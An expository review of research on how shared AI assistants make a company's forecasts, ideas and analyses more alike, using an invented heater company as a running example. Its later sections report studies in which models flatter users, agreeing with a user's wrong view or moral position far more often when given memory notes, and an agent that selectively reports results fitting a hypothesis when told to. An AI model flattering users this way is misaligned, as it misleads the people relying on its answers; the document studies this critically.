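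The prompt also contained an identifier, a long random number like those software attaches to records. When each copy had its own identifier, the groups did about as well as random choice. When all four copies had the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of groups for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average rate of taking part did not change, so testing one copy at a time would not have revealed the problem. But the loss rose to 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, which is worse than if no copy had ever taken part.

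Most of the models' choices fitted the rule of taking part only if the identifier fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Identical prompts alone did not make the copies agree. When the prompt contained no identifier, GPT-6 Sol was unanimous in 39% of groups, close to the 33% expected if each copy had chosen independently and taken part at the same overall rate. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, followed the rule only weakly, and its groups were unanimous a third of the time even with a shared identifier. All four copies in a group were always the same model, so whether they acted independently depended on what the prompt contained.

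Identifiers that begin with the time of their creation led to a different failure. Those created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Four copies, each with its own identifier of this kind, took part about 95% of the time instead of a third. In the earlier formula, the shared identifier mainly raised the covariance between the copies, while the time-stamped ones mainly created a bias.

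Ezaki and colleagues then told the models to choose at random and independently of one another. With a shared identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. Using different models may not help much either, because GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time when given the same identifiers. However, the researchers did not test mixed groups.

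Taking part at random has no right answer, so these choices are correlated but aren't mistakes. Few employees will ask an assistant to make a random choice for them, but the result suggests that nine managers who paste the same market report into the assistant will get more similar answers than nine who each describe their own customers. We don't know how large this difference would be for forecasts, because the model would still apply the same general picture of the market for all nine managers.

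### Forecasting errors and the outcome they share

Forecasting real events is closer to the heater company's problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used 568 yes-or-no questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, taken from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Three models that are now well out of date (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) read each question with its background and gave a probability. Each forecast's error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting a Yes as 1 and a No as 0, so a forecast of 80% for something that happened had an error of −0.2.

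The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Since the models might have seen some of the answers in training, Spiro flagged the 154 questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single oracle with some noise. By the formula for the effective number of judges, they would be equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters.

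Both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome, which can make them correlated even when the forecasters' clues are wrong independently of each other. Suppose questions resolve Yes half the time, and two forecasters each get a separate clue that is right 70% of the time. Each forecasts 70% when their clue points to Yes and 30% when it points to No. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Given the outcome, their clues are independent. Yet the correlation between their errors is 0.84, higher than Spiro's figure for the three models.

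This happens because a cautious forecaster's estimate is always somewhat too low when the answer is Yes and somewhat too high when it is No. Each of the two forecasters is off by −0.42 on average on Yes questions and by +0.42 on No questions. They share this swing, which is much larger than the differences between their two clues. If we make the clues just informative enough to match the accuracy of Spiro's three models, r in this simplified setting is still about 0.70.

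So the r of 0.77 is much weaker evidence of shared flaws than it looks. It is also a poor guide to how much a second forecaster adds. If a thousand people each had such a clue, their average forecast would be very close to 58% when the answer is Yes and 42% when it is No. Anyone who knew how the forecasts were made could infer the answer from that average with near certainty, even though the thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two independent judges under the formula. A better test would be to compute the correlation separately for questions that resolved Yes and questions that resolved No, which gives zero in the example.

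Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found between human forecasters. A fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same questions, calculated in the same way.

All three models overestimated the chance of a Yes, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. Averaging their estimates would not remove that bias, and the correlation of 0.77 does not reflect it.

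People may have had the same bias before the models did. Spiro sorted the questions into five topics and compared how far the models and the Metaculus forecasters had overestimated in each. Before ChatGPT came out, the two patterns correlated at 0.87, and both groups overestimated by 25 points on technology questions. Spiro infers that the models picked up human biases from their training text. But the correlation rests on only five topics, and scoring both groups against the same outcomes also inflates it. If most of the 16 technology questions happened to resolve No, both groups would look too optimistic about technology.

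If Spiro's inference is right, the heater company's situation resembles its worst case, in which the assistant makes an error that the managers already share. If nine managers overestimated the market, the assistant would confirm their estimate. This would not make their forecast much worse, but they would lose a chance to discover the mistake.

### Looking for the models' errors in people's forecasts

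Flaws that AI models share can harm a company only if its employees use the models' answers. Spiro therefore looked for signs that people's forecasts had moved towards the models' after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For 179 questions open at the time, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after January 2023.

The community had moved in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But the eventual outcome was often in that direction too, so the news alone could have moved people that way. After allowing for movement towards the outcome, the community moved about 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points that separated them (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7), which could easily be chance.

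It could also be a real effect that the study was too small to detect. If the true effect were as large as the one Spiro observed, the study would have had only about a 23% chance of finding it. Spiro estimates that detecting it would take about 500 questions. The timing also weakens the test. None of the three models existed in early 2023, so the test works only if the first version of ChatGPT erred in the same way as its successors. The test also looked at the community just two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have been in the habit of asking an AI.

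Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models. The mean squared error of their combined forecasts was 0.084, about half the error of the best of the three models. The site combines forecasts by taking the median, which hardly changes if a few people copy a chatbot. The heater company's managers have no record of beating the assistant, and they would probably average their figures.

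### Image labels and the loss of what only people know

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, traced how an AI's errors affect individuals' answers and, through them, the accuracy of a group. They were interested in "unique human knowledge", their term for what people know and the AI does not. Taudien, Fügener and colleagues (2022) later reused the data and described the experiment in detail in *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*.

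On 8 August 2019, each of 458 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted the same 100 photographs into ten classes. Several classes were easy to confuse, such as two breeds of dog. Participants earned five cents per correct answer on top of a fixed payment. One group of 146 worked alone. Another 160 saw the class that an image-recognition program suggested, and the remaining 152 saw both the suggestion and the program's level of certainty. The program, a version of Google's Inception network, classified 77 of the 100 photographs correctly.

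People who saw the AI's suggestions classified more images correctly, but their answers became more alike and they lost some of their unique knowledge. Fügener and colleagues then used the answers to simulate groups of various sizes. Larger groups gained nothing from the advice, and the simulated groups with AI were far less effective than groups without it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose people working alone recognize 75% of the 77 images the program gets right and 50% of the 23 it gets wrong, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Each person then gets about 69 of the 100 images right. The most common answer in a very large group is right every time, because no wrong class gets as many votes as the right one.

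Now suppose that everyone copies the program on 40% of the images, chosen at random. Each person's score rises to about 72. But on the 23 images that the program gets wrong, only 30% of people give the right answer, while 43% give the program's answer. The group therefore gets all 23 wrong, and its score falls from 100 to 77, the same as the program's. In this example, the group starts getting those images wrong once people copy the program about 31% of the time.

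Telling people how certain the program was did not solve the problem. According to Taudien and colleagues, it made people accept fewer suggestions overall, including correct ones. Personalizing the advice worked at every group size that Fügener and colleagues tested, so per-user adaptation can help as well as cause fragmentation. The personalized advice in this case did not mean telling people what they wanted to hear.

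*Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta, 2022) develops the idea by working out when to withhold advice altogether. In its model, the harm from wrong advice grows relative to the benefit of correct advice as the crowd gets larger, so larger crowds should receive less advice. In another experiment with images, groups were more accurate when the amount of advice depended on the size of the crowd. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original study, so this work extends their findings but does not independently replicate them.

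These results may not fully apply to an office in 2026. The program could only name a class, not explain itself or answer a follow-up question, and a current assistant would label such photographs far more accurately. As the voting example with the heater managers showed, a sufficiently accurate assistant improves the group as well as its members. The simulated groups also consisted of strangers who never spoke to each other. The mechanism carries over best, because it requires only that people sometimes copy a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right.

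### Why people copy and how sure they become

In four studies with 1,445 online workers, Liel and Zalmanson's *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* found that substantial shares followed wrong AI recommendations about simple images, even though the task was easy. The usual explanations are that people trust the AI to know better or want to save effort. Liel and Zalmanson propose a third explanation: people feel they are supposed to follow an algorithm that has a legitimate place in their work. If so, the pressure may well be stronger in a company whose management has bought the assistant and encourages everyone to use it.

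Advice also changes how sure people are of their mistakes. Taudien and colleagues asked everyone to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. People who saw only the program's suggestion were more certain than the unaided group, by 0.11 points for images they got right and 0.26 points for images they got wrong. At the heater meeting, nine managers with a shared error might therefore also be more confident than they would have been without the assistant. People who also saw how certain the program was were slightly less certain of their wrong answers than the unaided group, although this display did little to preserve what only people knew.

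### Evidence from people who make forecasts

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* involved no AI, but it studied a task closer to sales forecasting than labeling images is. It tracked how much public information users of Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings, viewed before making a forecast. The more they viewed, the less weight they put on what they knew privately. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it left out useful private information. An assistant that gives all nine managers the same summary of the market could have the same effect, even if the summary contains no mistakes.

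*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes a correction for group averages that give an AI's forecast too much or too little weight. Each person makes a forecast before and after seeing the AI's advice, and the correction moves the average of the final forecasts towards or away from the average of the initial ones. With the heater company's invented numbers, it would move the average slightly more than halfway back. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected average was at least as accurate as the uncorrected one, and often more accurate.

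The main contrary evidence comes from *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), in which people made forecasts with the help of a language model. Those with a capable assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose less powerful model gave no specific forecasts. Even an assistant that was deliberately noisy improved people's forecasts. The researchers found no consistent sign that the assistants had made people's predictions more alike and so damaged the wisdom of the crowd.

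Differences between the two kinds of task could explain this. In the image experiment, the program offered one label per picture, which people could accept without thinking. A conversation about a forecast gives people arguments as well as a number, and two people may draw different conclusions from it. The forecasters may also have shared some errors before they got advice, which the advice could have reduced.

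Still, failing to find a loss of variety doesn't show that there was none. A more recent experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), found that AI advice brought people's choices closer together, even though the AI was sycophantic. Choices can converge because everyone has learned the same facts or because everyone has copied the same mistake. To distinguish the two, a company would have to look at cases where the assistant was wrong and count how many of its people had been right before they asked.

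## Whether AI makes a team's ideas and work more alike

There is no single right way to sell the heater, so nobody can calculate the errors in the nine managers' proposals or the correlation between those errors. Studies differ on how AI affects the variety of such proposals, partly because they measure different things.

### How researchers measure variety

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) points out that a single idea can be good or novel, but only a set of ideas can be diverse. All nine managers' proposals can therefore improve even as they become more alike.

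Many studies measure diversity with text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If we picture each list as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers can subtract the cosine from 1 to get the distance between two texts, then average the distances over all pairs.

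This average can be the same for sets of proposals with very different numbers of distinct ideas. Suppose eight managers propose renting heaters to landlords, in the same words, and a ninth proposes something so different that its distance from the others is 1. Eight of the 36 pairs have a distance of 1 and the rest 0, so the average is 0.22. Nine proposals that all differ from each other by 0.22 would have the same average. To distinguish these cases, some researchers also calculate the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the texts differ. It is 1 for the first set and 8 for the second. Embeddings also don't fully separate content from wording, so two memos in the same jargon may look similar even if they recommend opposite things.

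A simpler method is to count the different ideas or words a group produces. A count is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how much the ideas differ. For example, heaters for dog kennels, heaters for cat baskets and a rental scheme for landlords count as three ideas, although the two heater ideas are nearly the same.

To compare data analyses, researchers can list the choices each analyst made, such as which years to include and which statistical method to use. The Jaccard similarity of two analyses is the number of choices they share divided by the number of different choices that appear in either. Two analysts who each make five choices and share four have a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67. This measure gives every choice the same weight, even though one choice may change the result and ten others may make no difference.

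### The average effect on creative work

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone, and found that AI made people's work more alike on average. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an effect size of d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a random result from the AI condition would be more homogeneous than a random result from the condition without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

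The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem and weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives proposing improvements to public transport as an example of a defined problem. Most brainstorming in companies resembles the transport task, so the overall average may understate the effect at work. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, but few studies support that result.

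An earlier meta-analysis (abstract reproduced by infoDOCKET, 2025) found a much larger loss of diversity, of 0.86 standard deviations, and a gain of 0.27 in creative performance. Both analyses found a loss of diversity, but its size evidently depends on which studies and measures researchers include.

In an early experiment, access to AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had had access to AI. Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness (roughly, how publishable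 the story was) by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, and the most creative writers gained little.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. These shifts are small on the full scale, but each is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range that the unaided stories' scores covered. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while readers get a narrower range of stories. Their measure compares whole texts, so it doesn't show whether the plots converged or only the way people told them.

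### Similar code, different solutions

Code makes it easier to separate the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 public submissions to 285 Kaggle contests from 2019 to mid-2026. Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning program for a given task.

The title refers to a small case, the use of 42 as a seed. Many programs need a seed, an arbitrary number that makes their random steps repeatable. Programmers have long liked to use 42 because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, about 42% used the number 42 when ChatGPT came out, and 91.9% did by May 2026.

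Burtch then measured similarity within each contest in two ways. One measure compared the words and symbols in the code, and the other used an embedding designed to find code that does similar things, whatever names the programmer chose. To check that the measures differed, Burtch built test programs that combined five modelling methods with five naming styles. The embedding placed programs with the same method closer together, while the word-based measure grouped those with the same naming style.

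After ChatGPT's release, submissions became more alike in wording. Compared with the earlier trend, the average distance between them fell by 0.0017 a month from a starting level of 0.78, or about 9% over three and a half years. Most of the convergence was in variable names and routine instructions for loading, rearranging and plotting data. The parts of the code that called machine-learning algorithms did not converge. Contestants who had competed before ChatGPT showed the same pattern, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

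Burtch found no significant convergence in approaches, though this is less certain than the convergence in wording. The estimated change in the distance between approaches was −0.0007 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0021 to 0.0006, so the data don't rule out a decline as fast as the one in wording. The effective rank of the approaches stayed about level, which is better evidence that they didn't converge. But approaches were more alike in contests with a larger share of AI-assisted submissions, which Burtch estimated from the style of the submissions' comments. Where this share was ten percentage points higher, the distance between approaches was 0.009 smaller, about half the corresponding difference in wording.

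### Do people converge on what they delegate?

Burtch's explanation is that programmers specify some choices and leave others to the assistant. A contestant may tell the assistant which algorithm to use but not which seed, so contestants' algorithms stay varied while their seeds become more alike. By this account, a manager who asks for help writing up a plan to rent heaters to landlords keeps their own idea, while one who asks for a plan to sell more heaters may get the same plan as everyone else.

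Doshi and Hauser's result fits this account, because their writers asked the AI for the story idea itself. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), a trial with more than a thousand students, also fits. According to Bocconi University, ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of the students' work but did not change the diversity of their ideas, while training in causal reasoning made their ideas more diverse. Burtch thinks the students used ChatGPT for the writing but kept their own ideas. Several of the trial's researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

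College application essays are harder to explain. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The words became more varied and the ideas more alike, which looks like the reverse of the pattern in code. Delegation can explain the ideas if applicants let the assistant decide what to write about. But they presumably delegated the wording too, and it did not become more uniform on this measure. The model's habits probably matter as well, since delegated choices converge only if the model tends to make the same choice for everyone, as with the seed. An assistant could also give each essay a varied vocabulary that is similar across essays.

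*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that both stories and research hypotheses varied more when AI supplied the ideas and people produced the finished work than when people supplied the ideas and AI finished them. Having people supply the ideas is therefore not always the best way to preserve variety. Perhaps people change an idea as they develop it, so two people who start from the same suggestion can produce different work.

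Burtch did not see the contestants' prompts, and inferred what they had delegated to AI from which parts of their work became more alike. A direct test would record each person's prompts and compare the choices they specified with those they left open. It would also have to account for people who write similar prompts. Participants in a brainstorming study described by Knowledge at Wharton often gave ChatGPT similar prompts, which may have caused some of the similarity in their ideas.

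How much people delegate to an assistant also depends on their incentives. Kaggle contestants try to beat each other, so they have a reason to look for unusual approaches. An employee who only wants a bug fixed may let the assistant choose the whole method, and Burtch expects approaches to converge more in such routine work.

### Forty AI analyses of one question

Some employees now delegate an entire analysis to an AI agent, a program that plans the work, writes the code and runs it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents all choose the same method. They had the agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 human research teams had studied this question with identical data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's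 Codex each did the analysis 20 times, with the same instructions and no memory of earlier runs, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

The agents used more than one method. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, or about 53 per run. Codex produced 359, about as many per run as a typical human team. No agent's analysis matched any human analysis on all 174 choices the researchers recorded.

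Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity and that Claude Code exceeded it, but by Jaccard similarity, Codex's analyses were more alike than the human teams' were. Two Codex analyses typically had a similarity of 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for two human analyses or two by Claude Code. The agents also resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the human teams (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex), although rival companies make them. Both agents tended to leave out the same data. Five of the 20 human teams included Eastern European countries in at least one analysis, but only two of Claude Code's runs and one of Codex's did.

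These similarities are calculated by pooling all the analyses in a group, so they mix variety within a run with variety between runs. If nine managers each ask an agent for a report, variety between runs matters more. If all nine reports used the same fifty methods, each would contain plenty of variety, but the last eight would add nothing to the first.

On most of the outcomes central to the original debate, the agents' estimates were distributed much like the human teams'. Only two of Claude Code's 20 reports and three of Codex's concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but 18 of its 20 reports now supported the hypothesis. Codex's total rose only from three to five. So two employees who word their requests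 differently could get nearly the same numbers but opposite conclusions. A company would miss this if it compared only the methods and estimates.

Other research also suggests that copies of one agent can disagree. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 copies of Claude Code tested six hypotheses about trading in a US share fund and disagreed roughly as much as human teams do. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varied both the model and the wording of the prompt. It argues that cheap, repeated analyses can reveal how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, but also make it easier to report only the convenient results. Alizadeh and colleagues' study used agents that worked without human help, so it does not show how much variety remains after an employee picks one analysis to present.

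### Technical and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for their own business units in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant that ran on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the solutions without knowing which condition each came from.

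| Arrangement | Quality compared with working alone without AI (standard deviations) | Share of solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Pairs with AI did slightly better than pairs without it, but the difference in average quality could easily be due to chance. Only the pairs with AI were clearly ahead of people working alone without it in top solutions.

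The experts also rated how technical each solution was. Among people working alone without AI, researchers proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to produce either clearly technical or clearly market-oriented solutions, probably depending on which partner had more influence. Pairs with AI produced more evenly balanced solutions.

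Each participant or pair first wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop. The gap in quality between the best and worst of the five was about the same with and without AI, which the researchers take as evidence against homogenization. But this gap doesn't measure how much the ideas differ in content, because five versions of one idea can also range from good to bad. In a note, the researchers report that the AI-assisted solutions were more similar to one another, as measured by embeddings.

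### Shared expertise or lost specialists

The narrowing gap between the two professions could be a gain. Balanced solutions scored as well as specialized ones, so participants did not lose quality by moving towards the middle. Employees who rarely worked on new products improved by 0.32 standard deviations when they worked alone with AI, whereas pairing two of them without AI brought almost no improvement. The company's executives had complained that people from the two professions struggled to find time to meet, and an assistant that can explain the commercial side to an engineer at any hour reduces that problem.

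But a middling technical score can have two causes. Suppose an engineer at the heater company has an idea for a ceramic heating element, and a marketing manager wants to rent heaters to landlords. The assistant might help the engineer add a price and a target customer, and help the marketing manager check that the heaters would survive several winters of use. Both proposals would then be more balanced, and they would still be different ideas. Alternatively, both people might accept the assistant's suggestion of an energy-saving heater with an app. Their proposals would also be balanced, but the company would have only one idea, and neither person would have used what only they knew.

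The Procter & Gamble results don't show which of these happened more often. AI-assisted solutions were more similar to each other, which suggests some loss of difference. But for many participants, the AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences in the final solution, and shared sentences can make texts look alike even when the ideas differ, as the Kaggle contests show. The narrowing probably helps a team that needs one sound proposal, but it may harm a company that collects proposals from many teams, and the quality ratings don't measure that harm. OpenAI makes a similar point about the student trial, where a clear, well-structured answer could score well whether or not anyone else had the same idea.

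There is also some evidence that a second specialist remains valuable. Pairs with AI produced a top solution about twice as often as individuals with AI, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pairs without AI were best at recognizing their own strongest idea, choosing it about half the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. The workshops lasted only a day and most participants did not know each other, so established teams may keep either more or fewer of their specialist differences.

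### People and AI searching together

An AI can also bring a group ideas that its members would not have had. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which players guessed a hidden word and, after each guess, got a score for how close it was in meaning. Each game lasted ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new player saw the best guess from the round before. In some games a different person played each round, in others one person played all ten, and in others Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played all ten. There were also mixed games, in which people and Gemini each played about half of the rounds.

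The mixed groups did best. Their highest score in a round averaged 83.5, compared with 69.4 when Gemini played alone, and they also did significantly better than the players in both kinds of human-only game. Gemini alone tended to get stuck; when the target was "compass", for example, it kept guessing words related to musical instruments. A mixture of Gemini and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 scored only 72.7, so adding a second model helped much less than adding people.

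Whether the mixed groups searched more widely than groups of people depends on the measure. Their guesses were about as varied as those of groups of people when measured by embedding distance. But people contributed more variety, measured by the share of unique words, when they played alongside the AI than when they played only with other people, and the AI contributed more than it did alone.

The result applies only partly to work, because few business problems give an exact score after every attempt. Another reason is that people in the mixed games made their guesses without an assistant, and the AI was one player among several. If all nine heater managers consult the same assistant, the model can influence every contribution. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* likewise found that variety sometimes peaked when only some of the work involved AI,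 at least with an AI designed to give more varied answers.

### When sameness is harmless or useful

Much of the convergence in the Kaggle contests would be welcome in a company. If everyone names variables and lays out files in the same way, colleagues can read, check and combine each other's work more easily. Shared document templates, units of measurement and definitions of terms such as "net sales" help in the same way, and consistency matters more than originality in all these choices.

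Sameness also does little harm when a choice hardly affects the result, as is usually the case with the seed 42, but it is risky when the choice matters and could be wrong for everyone. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on a public leaderboard during the contest and ranks them on a private one at the end. Burtch found that scores fell further from the public leaderboard to the private one in contests where submissions were more alike. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if contestants shared a blind spot that the public scores did not reveal.

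Burtch therefore suggests asking whether a recommendation is good for the person who receives it and also what happens if many people adopt it. If the assistant gives all nine heater managers the same spreadsheet layout, they save time, but if the layout includes a formula that assumes an unusually cold winter, all nine forecasts contain the same error.

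## How assistants come to give colleagues different answers

An assistant that gives colleagues the same errors and habits can also give them different answers, because it adapts to each user. The harm depends on whether this adaptation changes an answer's tone, choice of material or facts.

### From a chat to a changed prompt

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) divide what memory software does into three steps. The software extracts short notes from past conversations, retrieves those that seem relevant to a new question, and inserts them into the prompt, which is the full text the model receives. The model stays the same, but two managers who type the same question send it different prompts because their notes differ.

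Suppose the sales manager tells the assistant that the heater market must be growing because a large retailer has doubled its order. The assistant replies that one retailer's order is weak evidence about the whole market. The software then saves the note "User believes the heater market is growing." Weeks later, the manager asks how many heaters the company will sell next winter. The software finds the note because it is close in meaning to the question, and adds it to the prompt. The finance manager's prompt instead contains a note about tight household budgets.

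Users rarely decide what the software stores. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that ChatGPT had made over 95% of them without a command from the user. It can store even a passing remark. In an example from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a user wrote "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saved "User prefers work-life balance".

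At other times the software doesn't save what a user repeats. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, typed a set of political opinions into ChatGPT up to ten times, and it saved none of them. It saved the opinions when they gave reasons and answered its follow-up questions. The first, on abortion, took eight messages. ChatGPT saved the next two at once, which they typed as single sentences in new chats.

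A note can also remain after the user's belief has changed. For an experiment on how such profiles grow, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) used an instruction to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, because memory products tend to keep existing entries. If the sales manager stops believing that the market is growing but doesn't tell the assistant, the old note may remain.

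### Style, relevance and verdict

Some of the differences are harmless. The finance manager may get a table and the sales manager three short paragraphs, with the same forecast in both. An assistant can also choose material to suit a person's job, so that purchasing reads about the price of heating elements and marketing reads about who buys heaters. Managers who have read different true facts may still draw different conclusions, but each can tell the others what they know. Colleagues get directly conflicting accounts only when the assistant changes its factual claims or its conclusions, such as the forecast, from one person to another.

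*ConMem* (2026) offers a way to tell these cases apart. It compares the answers to one question with and without a particular memory. An auditing model then labels the change. A change is useful if it is relevant, supported by the user's history and no broader than that history justifies. It is unnecessary if it is mild but irrelevant, risky if it rests, for example, on an unsupported or overgeneralized memory, and neutral if the memory made no real difference. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) likewise counts the use of memory as sycophancy only when a stored belief or preference shapes an answer that should rest on objective evidence.

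A company could run a simple version of this test by asking for the heater forecast several times with memory on and several times with it off. The layout and examples may differ, but the number should change only if the memory contains evidence about the market.

### How context changes agreement

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories to measure changes in verdicts. For about two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each.

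The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile that software had distilled from that history.

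| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's chats (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile raised agreement far more than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues point out that this may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Knowledge of the user also can't explain the whole effect of the conversations, because agreement still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama when the researchers used unrelated factual conversations of the same length. GPT 5.1's results suggest that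 a model can receive a user's history without becoming more agreeable.

These were students with personal problems, and the researchers built the profiles themselves because they could not test the memory features of commercial products directly. The result applies best to disputes between colleagues. If the heads of sales and production quarrel over a missed delivery and each asks an assistant "Was I wrong?", it may tell both of them no. This could happen even without memory, because the models' answers often favored the user when they had no context.

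### What the notes leave out

Bensal and colleagues traced the problem to a particular step using generated conversations in which a user states a misconception and the assistant politely corrects it. A model later answered questions for which the misconception pointed to a wrong option. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong option on questions it got right without any context.

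Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer on 1.6% of moral dilemmas when the prompt contained the whole earlier conversation, and on 40.2% when it contained notes that Mem0, a commercial memory service, had made from the same conversation. Most people agree on the answers to these dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 6.1% to 41.0%. With Zep, another memory service, the rates were lower, at about 16% for Sonnet 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.2.

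The effect was much smaller for questions about science and medicine. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5% to 4.3% with Mem0, and the highest rate among the five models was 14.4%. The researchers found no meaningful effect in mathematics. They suggest that sycophancy is strongest where questions are ambiguous and the model is less confident. If so, the heater company's managers are more likely to get sycophantic answers about next winter's demand than about last winter's sales.

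The notes mislead the model because they tend to include the user's claim but leave out the assistant's correction. In one conversation, a user argued that smoking habits are similar across dietary groups, and the assistant replied that they often differ. Mem0 stored only the user's view, and GPT-5.2 then changed a correct answer to a wrong one. When the researchers replaced the note with a summary of both sides, the model kept its correct answer.

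They also separated the effect of the notes' content from the effect of how the prompt introduces them. With a minimal prompt, models switched on 12.6% of the moral dilemmas when they received the full conversation and 27.7% when they received the notes. A prompt that presented the same material as memories raised these figures to 21.4% and 31.2%. The loss of content therefore has a larger effect than the label, though the label alone has some.

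Mem0's results were almost the same whether the assistant had supported or challenged the misconception, but the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. So the sales manager's note would probably do little harm if the chat had ended with "You're right, one order doesn't prove much", but few people end a chat by admitting they were wrong.

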